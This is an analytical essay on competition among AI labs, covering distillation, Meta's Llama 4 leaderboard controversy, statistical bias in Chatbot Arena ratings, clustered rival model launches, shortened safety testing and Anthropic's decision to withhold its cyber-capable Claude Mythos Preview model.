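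Some Chinese labs probably distilled American models on a large scale, since two competing companies and the US government all say so. It is much less clear how much this helped them. Anthropic says the labs' progress depends "in significant part" on distillation, but it has published no measurement, and it uses the claim to argue for limits on chip sales to China. It attributes less than 1% of the exchanges it counted to DeepSeek. That could still matter, because 150,000 good examples would equal almost a fifth of the number DeepSeek used to train its small models.

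Whether a lab gains by waiting depends on how much distillation speeds up its rivals. Suppose the open-weight labs in the earlier example would need eight months to catch up on their own, but work twice as fast once they can distil the leader's model. The leader's margin again starts at $80 million a month if it releases immediately, and shrinks in proportion to the remaining gap.

| Months held | Earnings if release doesn't help rivals | Earnings if release doubles their speed | Month in which rivals then catch up |
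|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $160 million | $160 million | 4 |
| 2 | $40 million | $90 million | 5 |
| 4 | $0 | $40 million | 6 |

Waiting still reduces sales, but it now also keeps the lab ahead for longer. If the lab never sells the model, it gives up $160 million and stays ahead for eight months instead of four. That is worth doing if each extra month ahead is worth more than $40 million, which might be the case if the lab's own AI systems could improve its next model faster than rivals can copy the last one. If a month is worth less, the lab should release at once. Holding the model for two or four months is never the best choice here, because the lab gives up its most profitable months of sales to stay ahead for only an extra month or two.

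One lab's decision to wait achieves less if rivals have other ways to catch up. Commey treats each route to an equally good model as having a constant chance of success per month. With independent routes the chances add up, so the average time to success is

1 / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …),

where each λ is one divided by the average time that route would take alone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rival would need 12 months by its own research, 6 by distilling another lab's similar model and 4 by distilling the leader's. With all three routes open it succeeds after 2 months on average. If the leader withholds its model, the rival needs 4 months, so the leader gains only two.

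If no other lab has a comparable model to distil, withholding raises the average from 3 months to 12. Distillation therefore gives a lab that is far ahead of everyone a much stronger reason to withhold a model than it gives one of several labs at about the same level.

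## Llama 4 and the pressure of public rankings

DeepSeek put pressure on OpenAI mainly by giving away a model that OpenAI's customers could use instead. A lab can also come under pressure when a public ranking lists a rival's model above its own. The best-known ranking in 2025 was Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can compare AI models for free. That April, Meta launched Llama 4 with a high place in this ranking, but the ranked version was different from the one people could download.

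### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

A visitor to the site types a question and gets answers from two anonymous models, which the site chooses. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor then votes for the first answer, the second answer, a tie or "both are bad", and sees the models' names only afterwards. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and other universities started the site in 2023, and by January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people.

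A simple count of wins would favour models that had met weak opponents. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain that the site instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their matches. It finds the ratings that best fit all the votes together. On the site's scale, which comes from chess, the chance that voters prefer model A to model B is

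1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400)).

This has the same shape as the formula behind Epoch AI's index, with an opposing model in place of a test. If a tie counts as half a win, rating gaps translate into these win rates:

| Rating gap | Win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

A model can therefore hold first place by 10 points and still lose almost half its comparisons with the second.

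Ratings also depend a good deal on chance. After 1,000 votes against equal opponents, a model's measured win rate is typically off by about 1.6 percentage points. Near 50%, each percentage point corresponds to about 7 rating points, so the rating is typically off by about 11 points, and the 95% interval extends about 22 points either way. After 3,000 votes, the typical error is about 6 points. To account for this, the ranking places one model behind another only if their intervals don't overlap, so several models can share first place.

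### The Llama 4 that Meta tested and the one it released

In early April 2025, Meta released two open-weight models, Llama 4 Maverick and the smaller Llama 4 Scout. Meta's announcement cited a rating of 1417 on Chatbot Arena for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick. That rating ranked second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Interconnects' *Llama 4* calls the rating the flagship result of the launch and criticizes Meta for not releasing the model that earned it.

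Users soon noticed that the Maverick they could download behaved differently from the test version. LMArena, which runs the ranking, published more than 2,000 of the test version's comparisons. In them, its answers were long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena then tested the released version, which ranked 32nd on April 12.

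LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the test version to appeal to voters, and promised to update its own rules (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Meta answered that it experiments with many versions of its models. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not expressly forbid customized versions and that Meta had labelled this one experimental, though without warning that its result did not apply to the public model.

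Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test questions. He said Meta had released the models "as soon as they were ready", so users saw uneven quality while services were still setting them up.

The formatting explains only part of the difference between the two versions. Chatbot Arena has a setting that adjusts for the length and layout of answers, and the test version fell from second place to fifth when it was applied. Presumably Meta's tuning had also changed something else that voters liked, or the setting doesn't fully adjust for style.

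The released model was also better than its 32nd place on Chatbot Arena suggests. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of 101 models at launch on a more general index. The Decoder noted that Chatbot Arena placed older models above widely used ones from Anthropic, and that the rating gaps were often marginal.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

Meta had tried many versions before the launch. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data from 2 million comparisons of 243 models from 42 developers. LMArena leaves unreleased models out of the data it publishes, so they also collected 5,864 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and asked each model who had made it. They counted 27 unreleased models from Meta, 10 from Google, 7 from Amazon and none from university laboratories. A separate ranking for models that read images had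 16 more from Meta.

These counts are approximate, since a model's answer about who trained it can be wrong. Several members of the team also worked at Cohere, which has its own models in the ranking.

A developer that tests many versions in private can publish only the best result. This overstates the model's quality even if all the versions are identical. Suppose each rating is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low. A single rating is right on average. The higher of two ratings is too low only if both are too low, which happens a quarter of the time, so on average it is 5 points too high.

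With the more realistic errors computed above, the best of several identical versions would on average be too high by this much:

| Versions tested | After 1,000 votes each | After 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the site itself by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the ratings' confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is statistical noise. That is correct, since two identical models with about 1,000 votes each would end up 12 points apart on average. But it supports the complaint, because noise alone was enough to move a model several places.

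The size of the gain is more disputed. In one passage of their paper, Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, but in another they report about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena replied that these figures depend on how much the simulated ratings vary, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The table gives 14 points for the same case, so LMArena's estimate seems about right if the versions are equally good.

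In practice, however, the versions' true ratings differ. Suppose they typically vary by 20 points, and each measured rating has a typical error of 11 points. The best of 27 versions would then score about 46 points above the average one. About 35 of those points would reflect a real advantage with voters, and new votes after the release would remove only the other 11, which came from luck.

LMArena considers the real part of the gain good, because a ranking should help developers find their best model. This assumes that the version voters like most is also the most useful one. Llama 4 gives reason to doubt that, as does an experiment in which Singh and colleagues trained a small model on varying amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. As the amount increased, the model's win rate on questions taken from the site rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on a general knowledge exam fell from 66.5%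 to 65.9%. LMArena answered that the first test has only 500 questions and uses an AI model as the judge, so the gain may be smaller with human voters.

LMArena also denied favouring large labs, saying that any developer could test as many versions as the site had capacity for. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, but promised to state in future that developers may test several versions. Smaller developers could easily have missed an option that the policy did not spell out. LMArena (2025) included the option in the rules it published in September, under which it also marks the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until the model has enough votes from after the release.

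Luck alone can't explain why the released Maverick ranked 30 places below the test version. More seriously, Meta advertised the rating of a model it had not released.

### What a ranking does to release dates

Chatbot Arena lists only models that the public can use, so a lab can't take first place with a model it keeps internal. Releasing a model that is only slightly better than a rival's can move a lab into first place, but once it is there, releasing an even better one doesn't raise its rank. A ranking therefore gives a lab the most reason to release when it is just behind a rival or expects one to overtake it, and the least when it is far ahead. This fits the common argument, except that only a public lead counts. A lab that is second in public but a year ahead in private still has to release a model if it wants first place.

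The lab can still hold back its strongest model, as OpenAI did when it launched ChatGPT. Models typically stay at the top of the rankings for only a few weeks, so a lab that wants to stay first needs frequent small releases more than occasional large ones.

A week in November 2024 looks like an example. Google took first place on Chatbot Arena with an experimental Gemini model on November 14. OpenAI overtook it on November 20 with a new version of GPT-4o, and Google retook the lead the next day with another Gemini model. Since Google can't have developed a model in a day, Singh and colleagues infer that it was testing several versions at once, in which case it could have had one ready to release when it lost the lead. But Google may have planned the date beforehand, so the episode only suggests that it was responding to OpenAI.

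Labs can partly get around the rule that only public models count by publishing test results for unreleased ones. When Meta launched Maverick, it also published results for Llama 4 Behemoth, a larger model that was still in training, and claimed that it beat GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics tests. A lab can get publicity this way, but outsiders can't check the results.

Anonymous testing also makes it easier for a lab to delay a release. LMArena sends the developer the rating of an unreleased model along with conversations that can help improve it, so the lab learns where the model would rank and gets some of the user feedback that otherwise requires a release. However, the test may alert rivals. Singh and colleagues identified dozens of anonymous models, largely by prompting them to identify themselves, and a competing lab could do the same to learn that a launch is coming.

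### Whether customers, investors and staff respond to rank

Labs act as if rankings matter. Meta put its Chatbot Arena rating in the Llama 4 launch announcement. Anthropic and Google both cite Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, according to PYMNTS, which combines the results of standard tests instead of votes. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index and passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

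There is much less evidence that anyone outside the labs responds to rankings. In a news report kept by the AI Incident Database, Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, said that Maverick's second place had "really impressed" him and that he regretted not reading the small print. So a high rank can influence an expert's first impression, at least until he tries the model. PYMNTS names the trading firm Jump Trading, the hedge fund Balyasny and the software company Box as users of Fable 5.2, but that doesn't show they chose it for its rank. Companies of that size can test several models on their own work, where a model ranked two points lower might do better.

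The case that rankings influence investors and staff is weaker still. A lab that reaches first place has usually just released a better model, so any investment or job applications that follow could be due to the model rather than the rank. A better test would look at times when the ranking changes but the models do not, as when Epoch AI recalculates old scores and a different model comes out first. If new subscriptions or job applications then rose at the lab that moved into first place, its rank would be the likely cause.

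Artificial Analysis produced such a change in April 2025 when it started accepting multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A", which it had previously marked wrong. Llama 4 Scout rose from 36 to 43 on the index and Maverick from 49 to 50, although Meta had changed neither model. Data on how many people used Scout before and after would show whether the higher score attracted users.

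Rankings could still affect release dates even if they have little effect on customers. In the earlier example of two labs racing to release, giving the first lab just 51% of the market brought the first release forward by five months. If first place wins even a few extra customers, or a lab's managers believe it does, the lab has a reason to release sooner.

### When the tests lose their use

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks rankings are becoming obsolete. According to Hindustan Times, he argues that models were largely scoring close to the maximum on the standard tests by the time of GPT-4. He sees little point in using today's tests to compare old models with new ones.

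He is right that tests quickly stop distinguishing models, but wrong about when it happened. Meta's Maverick, released two years after GPT-4, scored 4% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, and 0% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. Epoch AI now lists best scores of 99% and 95%. These tests could still distinguish models long after GPT-4, but they can no longer distinguish the leading labs. A lab then gains no visible lead from doing better on them, and a ranking stays useful only if its operators keep adding harder tests.

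Pachocki prefers log-perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen. It is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next, so lower is better. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical probability rose from 37% with GPT-3.5 to 47% with the recent model.

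Pachocki published these figures to argue that labs should agree on limits to development, but a lab could also use such figures to show that it is ahead. Log-perplexity can be calculated for an unreleased model, so if investors and recruits accepted it as evidence, a lab would have less need to release a model to prove its strength. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures also helps competitors by giving them a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

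For now the figures can't replace a ranking. Other labs have not published theirs, and the averages would be hard to compare because labs divide text into different pieces. The measure may also miss much of what a model gains from later training in reasoning. Since the sample is OpenAI's own code, outsiders have to take the results on trust, as they did with Behemoth.

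## Rival launches within days of each other

If labs time their releases to hold a place in the rankings or to stop customers leaving, competing launches should often come close together. Since 2023 many have:

| Date | Launch | Rival launch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 14, 2023 | OpenAI's GPT-4 | Anthropic's first public Claude | Same day |
| May 13–14, 2024 | OpenAI's GPT-4o | Google's I/O conference, with new Gemini models | 1 day |
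| December 19–20, 2024 | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | OpenAI's o3, announced but not released | 1 day |
| November 18–24, 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 and 6 days |
| February 5, 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | Same day |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI (earlier xAI) | About 3 days |
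| September 2–3, 2026 | Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at first for selected customers | 1 day |
| November 9–10, 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 day |
| November 17–18, 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 1 day |

A list like this makes the labs look more responsive to each other than they are, because it leaves out every launch that had no rival launch within days of it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and OpenAI's next flagship did not get even a restricted release until 17 days later, according to AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026). A flagship also takes months to train and test, so a lab can't build one in response to a launch the day before. It can only choose when to release a model it has nearly finished.

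### The launches of November 2026

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagships between November 9 and 17, 2026. Reports give different release dates for Google's model, Gemini 4 Carbon. Khaleej Times' *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model with cybersecurity focus* (2026) gives October 28. TecAdmin (2026), a site that compiled the month's launches from the companies' own pages, gives November 10, and HelenTech's *Google、先行公開していた「Gemini 4 Carbon」を開発者や AI Ultra ユーザー向けにも提供開始* (2026) gives November 11.

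On October 28, Google released Carbon only to selected cybersecurity defenders. The general release, to developers, businesses and consumers, came on November 10, the date of Google's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026). Keverenge's *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026) gives the same date. At the time of the general release, it was probably already November 11 in Japan, where HelenTech is based.

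Carbon reached ordinary customers one day after Fable 5.2. Anthropic knew the wider release was coming because Sundar Pichai had promised it "soon" in his October post, which The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon* reproduces. Pichai also advertised Carbon's first place on Artificial Analysis's index. Fable 5.2 scored 65 to Carbon's 60, so Anthropic took first place before most of Google's customers could use Carbon.

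Anthropic's share sale explains the release date of Fable 5.2 as well as an attempt to preempt Google does. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026) reports that Anthropic began presenting the sale to investors on November 10, the day after it released the model. The public offering raised about $93.5 billion before fees. A company seeking that much money has good reason to show investors its best model first, whatever Google is doing.

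OpenAI was in a weaker position because it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, leaving September's GPT-6 Astra as its best public model. Fable 5.2 had beaten that model on some coding tests, and Carbon had passed it on Artificial Analysis's index at a lower price, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 on November 17, which moved OpenAI into second place. The next day Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which scored 61 by Google's account.

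OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2. OpenAI could not have built a model in that time, but it could have changed its price. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic charged $8 and $40 for Fable 5.2, and OpenAI then set the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI may have planned a 20% cut anyway, but the matching prices are stronger evidence than the launch date that it was reacting to Anthropic.

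OpenAI also adapted its sales pitch, claiming at launch that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks, at about 5% of the cost. Unless OpenAI had early access to Fable 5.2, it ran that comparison within the eight days. FORSMILE notes that the two models have the same price per token, so the difference in cost may come from the number of tokens used or the test conditions, which OpenAI chose.

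### How often chance would bring launches together

The labs release so many models that some launches will fall within days of each other even if no lab is reacting to another. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 major models from four companies between January 1 and November 18, 2026. OpenAI released 14 of them, Anthropic 12, Google 11 and Meta 7.

That period has 322 days. A rival's model released on a random day has a 3 in 322 chance of falling on the day of a given OpenAI launch, the day before or the day after. With 30 rival models, the chance that at least one falls in those three days is

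1 − (1 − 3/322)³⁰ ≈ 24.5%.

About a quarter of OpenAI's models would therefore have a rival's model within a day by luck alone.

Counting models is misleading, however, because labs often release several at once. OpenAI launched the three versions of GPT-5.6 on one day and the two GPT-6.2 models on another, so its 14 models came out on at most 11 dates. Its rivals also release models together, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The next table uses an assumed total of 25 launches for the rivals' 30 models. The last row is also calculated as if companies launched only on weekdays, which makes coincidences more likely.

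| What counts as a launch | OpenAI | Rivals | Chance of a rival launch within a day | Close launches expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each model, on any day | 14 | 30 | 24.5% | 3.4 |
| Each launch date, on any day | 11 | 25 | 21% | 2.3 |
| Each launch date, on weekdays only | 11 | 25 | 25% | 2.7 |

In 2026, OpenAI launched at least three models within a day of a rival's launch. GPT-5.3-Codex came out on the same day as Opus 4.6, and GPT-6.2 came out a day before Neon. GPT-6 Astra, which began rolling out on a Thursday according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*, came out a day after Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-5.6 may be a fourth case. News Anyway's *AI Lab Product Releases Accelerate* (2026) puts it within about 72 hours of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 but does not give Meta's release date.

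Three or more close launches would happen by chance about half the time, and four or more about a quarter of the time. There may be more close launches, because Amar Ujala gives only the month for several of OpenAI's others. But it would take at least six out of 11 to make chance an unlikely explanation, with a probability of about 3%. Counting models instead of dates would make the pattern look stronger. If GPT-5.6 counts as close, seven of OpenAI's 14 models came out within a day of a rival's, twice the number expected by chance, but five of those seven came from two launches.

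Launches in the same week are even weaker evidence. With 25 rival launches spread over the year, an OpenAI launch has a 70% chance of falling within seven days of one. So it is unremarkable that, as PYMNTS reported, Meta released Muse Wonder in the same week of October that Google opened Gemini 4 Argon to the public.

Launches can also bunch together for reasons unrelated to rivals. Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 just before the Lunar New Year, in a February week when Aksu TV Haber (2026) counted seven large models from different companies. Government checks can affect dates too. According to AI Central, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 in June to about 20 organizations that the US government had vetted, so its wider launch in July did not depend on OpenAI alone.

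The calculation can't rule out that labs react to each other. It covers only launches within a day of one of OpenAI's, so it leaves out Fable 5.2 and Carbon. It would also miss any response that took a few weeks, and the response with the best evidence took 23 days.

### "Code red" and GPT-5.2

Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025, and its executives pointed out that it ranked first on several leaderboards. Google also put the model into its search engine that day, according to Newsmax's *Google Launches Gemini 3, Embeds It to Search* (2025). Earlier versions had taken weeks or months to reach search. Only paying subscribers could use Gemini 3 in search at first, but the separate Gemini app already had more than 650 million monthly users, according to *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* by Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai (2025). Google could now offer a leading model to people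 who already used its products, which threatened OpenAI more directly than losing a place in a ranking.

Altman declared OpenAI's "code red" in a memo to staff on December 1. According to The Information and The Wall Street Journal, he told them to focus on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal. He postponed work on advertising, agents for shopping and health, and a personal assistant called Pulse.

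GPT-5.2 came out on December 11. Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal ‘code red’* cites insiders who described an urgent push to speed up its development. The Verge had reported a few days earlier that OpenAI had planned the launch for later in December and moved it up because of Google. But Fidji Simo, then head of OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the model had been in the works for many months, and that the extra resources had helped but were not the reason it came out that week.

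OpenAI probably brought the launch of GPT-5.2 forward. Simo is surely right that the company did not build the model in ten days, but it could still have changed the launch date. TechCrunch noted reports that some employees had asked for a later launch so they could improve the model. If The Verge had the original plan right, the launch moved by less than three weeks, since the planned date was also in December.

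Gemini 3 turned out to be a smaller threat than OpenAI had expected. On the day GPT-5.2 launched, Altman said Gemini 3 had affected the company's figures "less than feared", and GPT-5.2 Pro took back first place on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI had also overestimated its rivals before it launched ChatGPT.

### Signs of a reaction

An outsider can recognize a launch made in reaction to a rival by an internal message about the rival, a plan that changed after the rival's launch, or a product that came out before it was ready. There is some evidence of all three for GPT-5.2, although much of it comes from unnamed sources. Google's hurried launch of Bard in 2023 is at least as well documented. For most of the launches in the table, there is much less evidence of a reaction.

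According to TechCrunch, Anthropic and OpenAI had both planned launches for 10 a.m. Pacific time on February 5, 2026, until Anthropic moved the release of Opus 4.6 to 15 minutes earlier. The change affected only who got the first headlines, and it doesn't explain how the two companies came to choose the same hour.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, the day before Google's conference. Google had announced its date months earlier, while OpenAI announced its event only three days ahead. Customers could use GPT-4o for text straight away, but OpenAI also demonstrated a new voice feature that was far from ready, and most paying users did not get it until September. No internal message has come out to confirm that Google's conference was the reason for the timing.

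OpenAI also announced o3 months before releasing it. The announcement came on December 20, 2024, the day after Google released its own reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. OpenAI had set the date before Google's launch, because it had promised in early December to announce something on each of 12 working days, ending on December 20. It may still have chosen o3 for that day because of Google. GPT-4 and Claude launched on the same day in March 2023, but nothing else suggests that either company was reacting to the other.

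Announcing a model early takes far fewer resources than releasing it early, because the lab doesn't yet need the computing capacity to serve customers. The announcement can still persuade some customers to wait for the model. So in some launches where a rival seems to have forced a lab to release a model early, the rival may have forced only an early announcement.

Google's delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro suggests that a lab can hold back a model even when close rivals are launching theirs. Google had promised the model for June 2026, the month Anthropic released Fable 5 and OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6. AI Central reports that Google postponed it until July when business customers testing it found problems with its reasoning and coding. Amar Ujala's count of 11 Google models for the year does not include it.

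A rival's launch gives a lab reason to hurry only if its own model is good enough to compete. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $225 billion of market value in one day on the combined news of the flagship's delay and the departure of two leading researchers. But releasing a faulty flagship would not have won back many customers from Fable 5, and Google could still sell the cheaper Gemini 3.5 Flash, which came out on time.

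### Shorter safety tests

Labs can also save time before a launch by testing less. *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Cristina Criddle, Financial Times, April 2025) drew on eight people familiar with OpenAI's tests. They said staff and outside groups now had only days to check new models for dangerous abilities, instead of the months they once had. Some of those testing o3 had less than a week. A person who had tested GPT-4 said testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. The article attributed the change to pressure to release models quickly and keep up with competitors.

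OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and was confident in its methods. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation and competition could both explain the shorter testing, since automation speeds up some tests and competition makes a company keen to use the saved time to release sooner. Automated tests might still miss a problem that took people two months to notice.

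The article also reported a former employee's concern that OpenAI sometimes tested earlier versions of a model instead of the one it released. OpenAI said the versions were basically identical. The concern matters for o3 because OpenAI kept working on the model between announcing it and releasing it months later. Outsiders could examine the final version only near the end of that period, even though it had seemed to leave time for long tests. The time between announcing a model and releasing it is therefore a poor measure of how carefully a lab has tested it.

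A lab with a short lead can lose it by testing a model for a long time. OpenAI spent six months testing and improving GPT-4, twice the typical public lead since then. If a lab finished a model three months before its nearest rival and then tested it for six months, the rival could release an equally good model first by testing for less than three months.

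## Claude Mythos Preview: a leader withholds its strongest model

Anthropic risked losing its lead in this way in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and declined to sell it to the public. Nine weeks later it released a similar model, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. Anthropic published its reasons for holding Mythos Preview back, and outsiders tested the model, so the size of the lead and the motive are easier to examine than in most earlier cases.

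### Who got access and on what terms

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, after a 24-hour review to check that it would not damage the company's own systems. According to tests described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. It could also write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack a computer. Anthropic said these abilities were the main reason it did not offer the model generally, and that its safety policy did not require the decision.

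On April 7 Anthropic opened the model to selected organizations, on terms set out in its *Project Glasswing* (2026). The 11 launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic monitored their requests for misuse but did not block any, to avoid hindering the defenders.

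Anthropic said it did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. But it wanted to offer models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try these safeguards first on a less capable Opus model.

Claude Fable 5 came out on June 9, 63 days after the announcement. Anthropic describes it as a new model, so it was not simply the April model released late. Partners got the same model under the name Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity safeguards. The older Claude Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable 5 when a user asks about cybersecurity or most topics in biology and chemistry, or when Anthropic suspects distillation. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

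### How far ahead Anthropic was

The best direct comparison comes from the AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

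OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public on April 23, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. GPT-5.5 finished the same attack in 2 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview.

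| Test | Mythos Preview, earlier version | Mythos Preview, newer version | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-step attack on a company network | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Attack on an industrial control system | Not finished | 3 of 10 | Not finished |
| Expert-level security tasks | 68.6% | No figure | 71.4% |

Ten attempts per model are too few to measure a lead. If two equally good models finished nine of 20 attempts between them, there would be a more than one-in-three chance that one beat the other by at least 6 to 3. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, so the results don't show how either model would do against a well-protected company.

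Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 cybersecurity tests, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. It puts the version of Mythos that partners received about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Because GPT-5.5 came out half a month later, the difference between the two models is about three and a half months of normal progress. The intervals overlap, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

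This result also explains why some people saw no lead. Point Estimate's blog post *How good is Mythos?* calls Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 clearly tied in every evaluation. Epoch AI found that an early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5, and that several comparisons had used either this version or tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

Anthropic's lead looks smaller in general ability. Epoch AI has not scored Mythos Preview on its general index, but Fable 5 scored 161 at launch to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160, according to ProPakistani. At the usual pace of 14 points a year, one point is less than four weeks of progress. Anthropic described Fable 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, so Mythos Preview was probably about level with GPT-5.5 Pro.

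The size of the lead also depended on the kind of work. *How OpenAI's recently released GPT-5.5 stacks up with Anthropic's gated Claude Mythos* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview scored 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, while GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%. On a test of computer use, Mythos Preview scored 79.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.7%. Buntz warns that such comparisons are imprecise.

Anthropic therefore had a lead of perhaps a few months in writing exploits and a few weeks in general ability. Both were far from decisive, so this case counts against the claim that close rivals force a lab to release its best model.

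### Four explanations and what they predict

Anthropic said it withheld the model because criminals could misuse it. The Decoder raised the possibility that Anthropic was really short of computing capacity, though without evidence. Skeptics, as Epoch AI notes, accused Anthropic of exaggerating the model's abilities, which would make the restriction a form of publicity. The common argument suggests a fourth explanation, that Anthropic could afford to wait because no rival had an equal model. Several of these could be true at once, but they predict different behavior:

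| Explanation | Price | Access | Public release | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger of misuse | Low for defenders | Organizations that protect software | When safeguards work | Strict for the public, looser for defenders |
| Scarce capacity | High | Whoever pays most | When more chips are available | Nothing special |
| Publicity | Unimportant | Famous names | Once attention has peaked | Prominent, but not necessarily effective |
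| No pressure from rivals | High until a rival catches up | Customers but not rival labs | When a rival catches up | Nothing special |

Anthropic's prices don't show why it withheld the model. It charged partners $25 and $125 in April, then $10 and $50 for the new model in June. This 60% drop came after GPT-5.5 appeared, as one would expect if Anthropic had briefly had no rival, but the new model may also have been cheaper to run. The $100 million of free use fits the misuse explanation better than a chip shortage, because a lab that was only short of chips would have sold that capacity.

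The rules on access are better evidence of why Anthropic withheld the model. JPMorganChase could use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in its systems but not for ordinary programming, however much it was willing to pay. A shortage of capacity doesn't explain that restriction. Google was also a partner even though it develops competing models, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to keep the model from rivals, although the terms limited what Google could do with it. Publicity could explain the famous partners, but it hardly explains why Anthropic included more than 40 other organizations that its announcement did not name.

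The clearest evidence of Anthropic's motive comes from June 9, when it offered the same underlying model at the same price as Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and restricted only Mythos 5, the version without cybersecurity safeguards. The two versions presumably take about as much computing to serve, so capacity can't explain why Anthropic restricted only one, but the danger of misuse does. This is direct evidence for June but only indirect evidence for April, when Anthropic offered no public version.

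Capacity was still scarce. Anthropic included Fable 5 in subscriptions only until June 22, after which subscribers would have to pay for their use, and it promised to restore the model to the plans when capacity allowed. It responded to the shortage by charging more instead of turning customers away, and it could have done the same in April by selling Mythos Preview to anyone at the partners' price.

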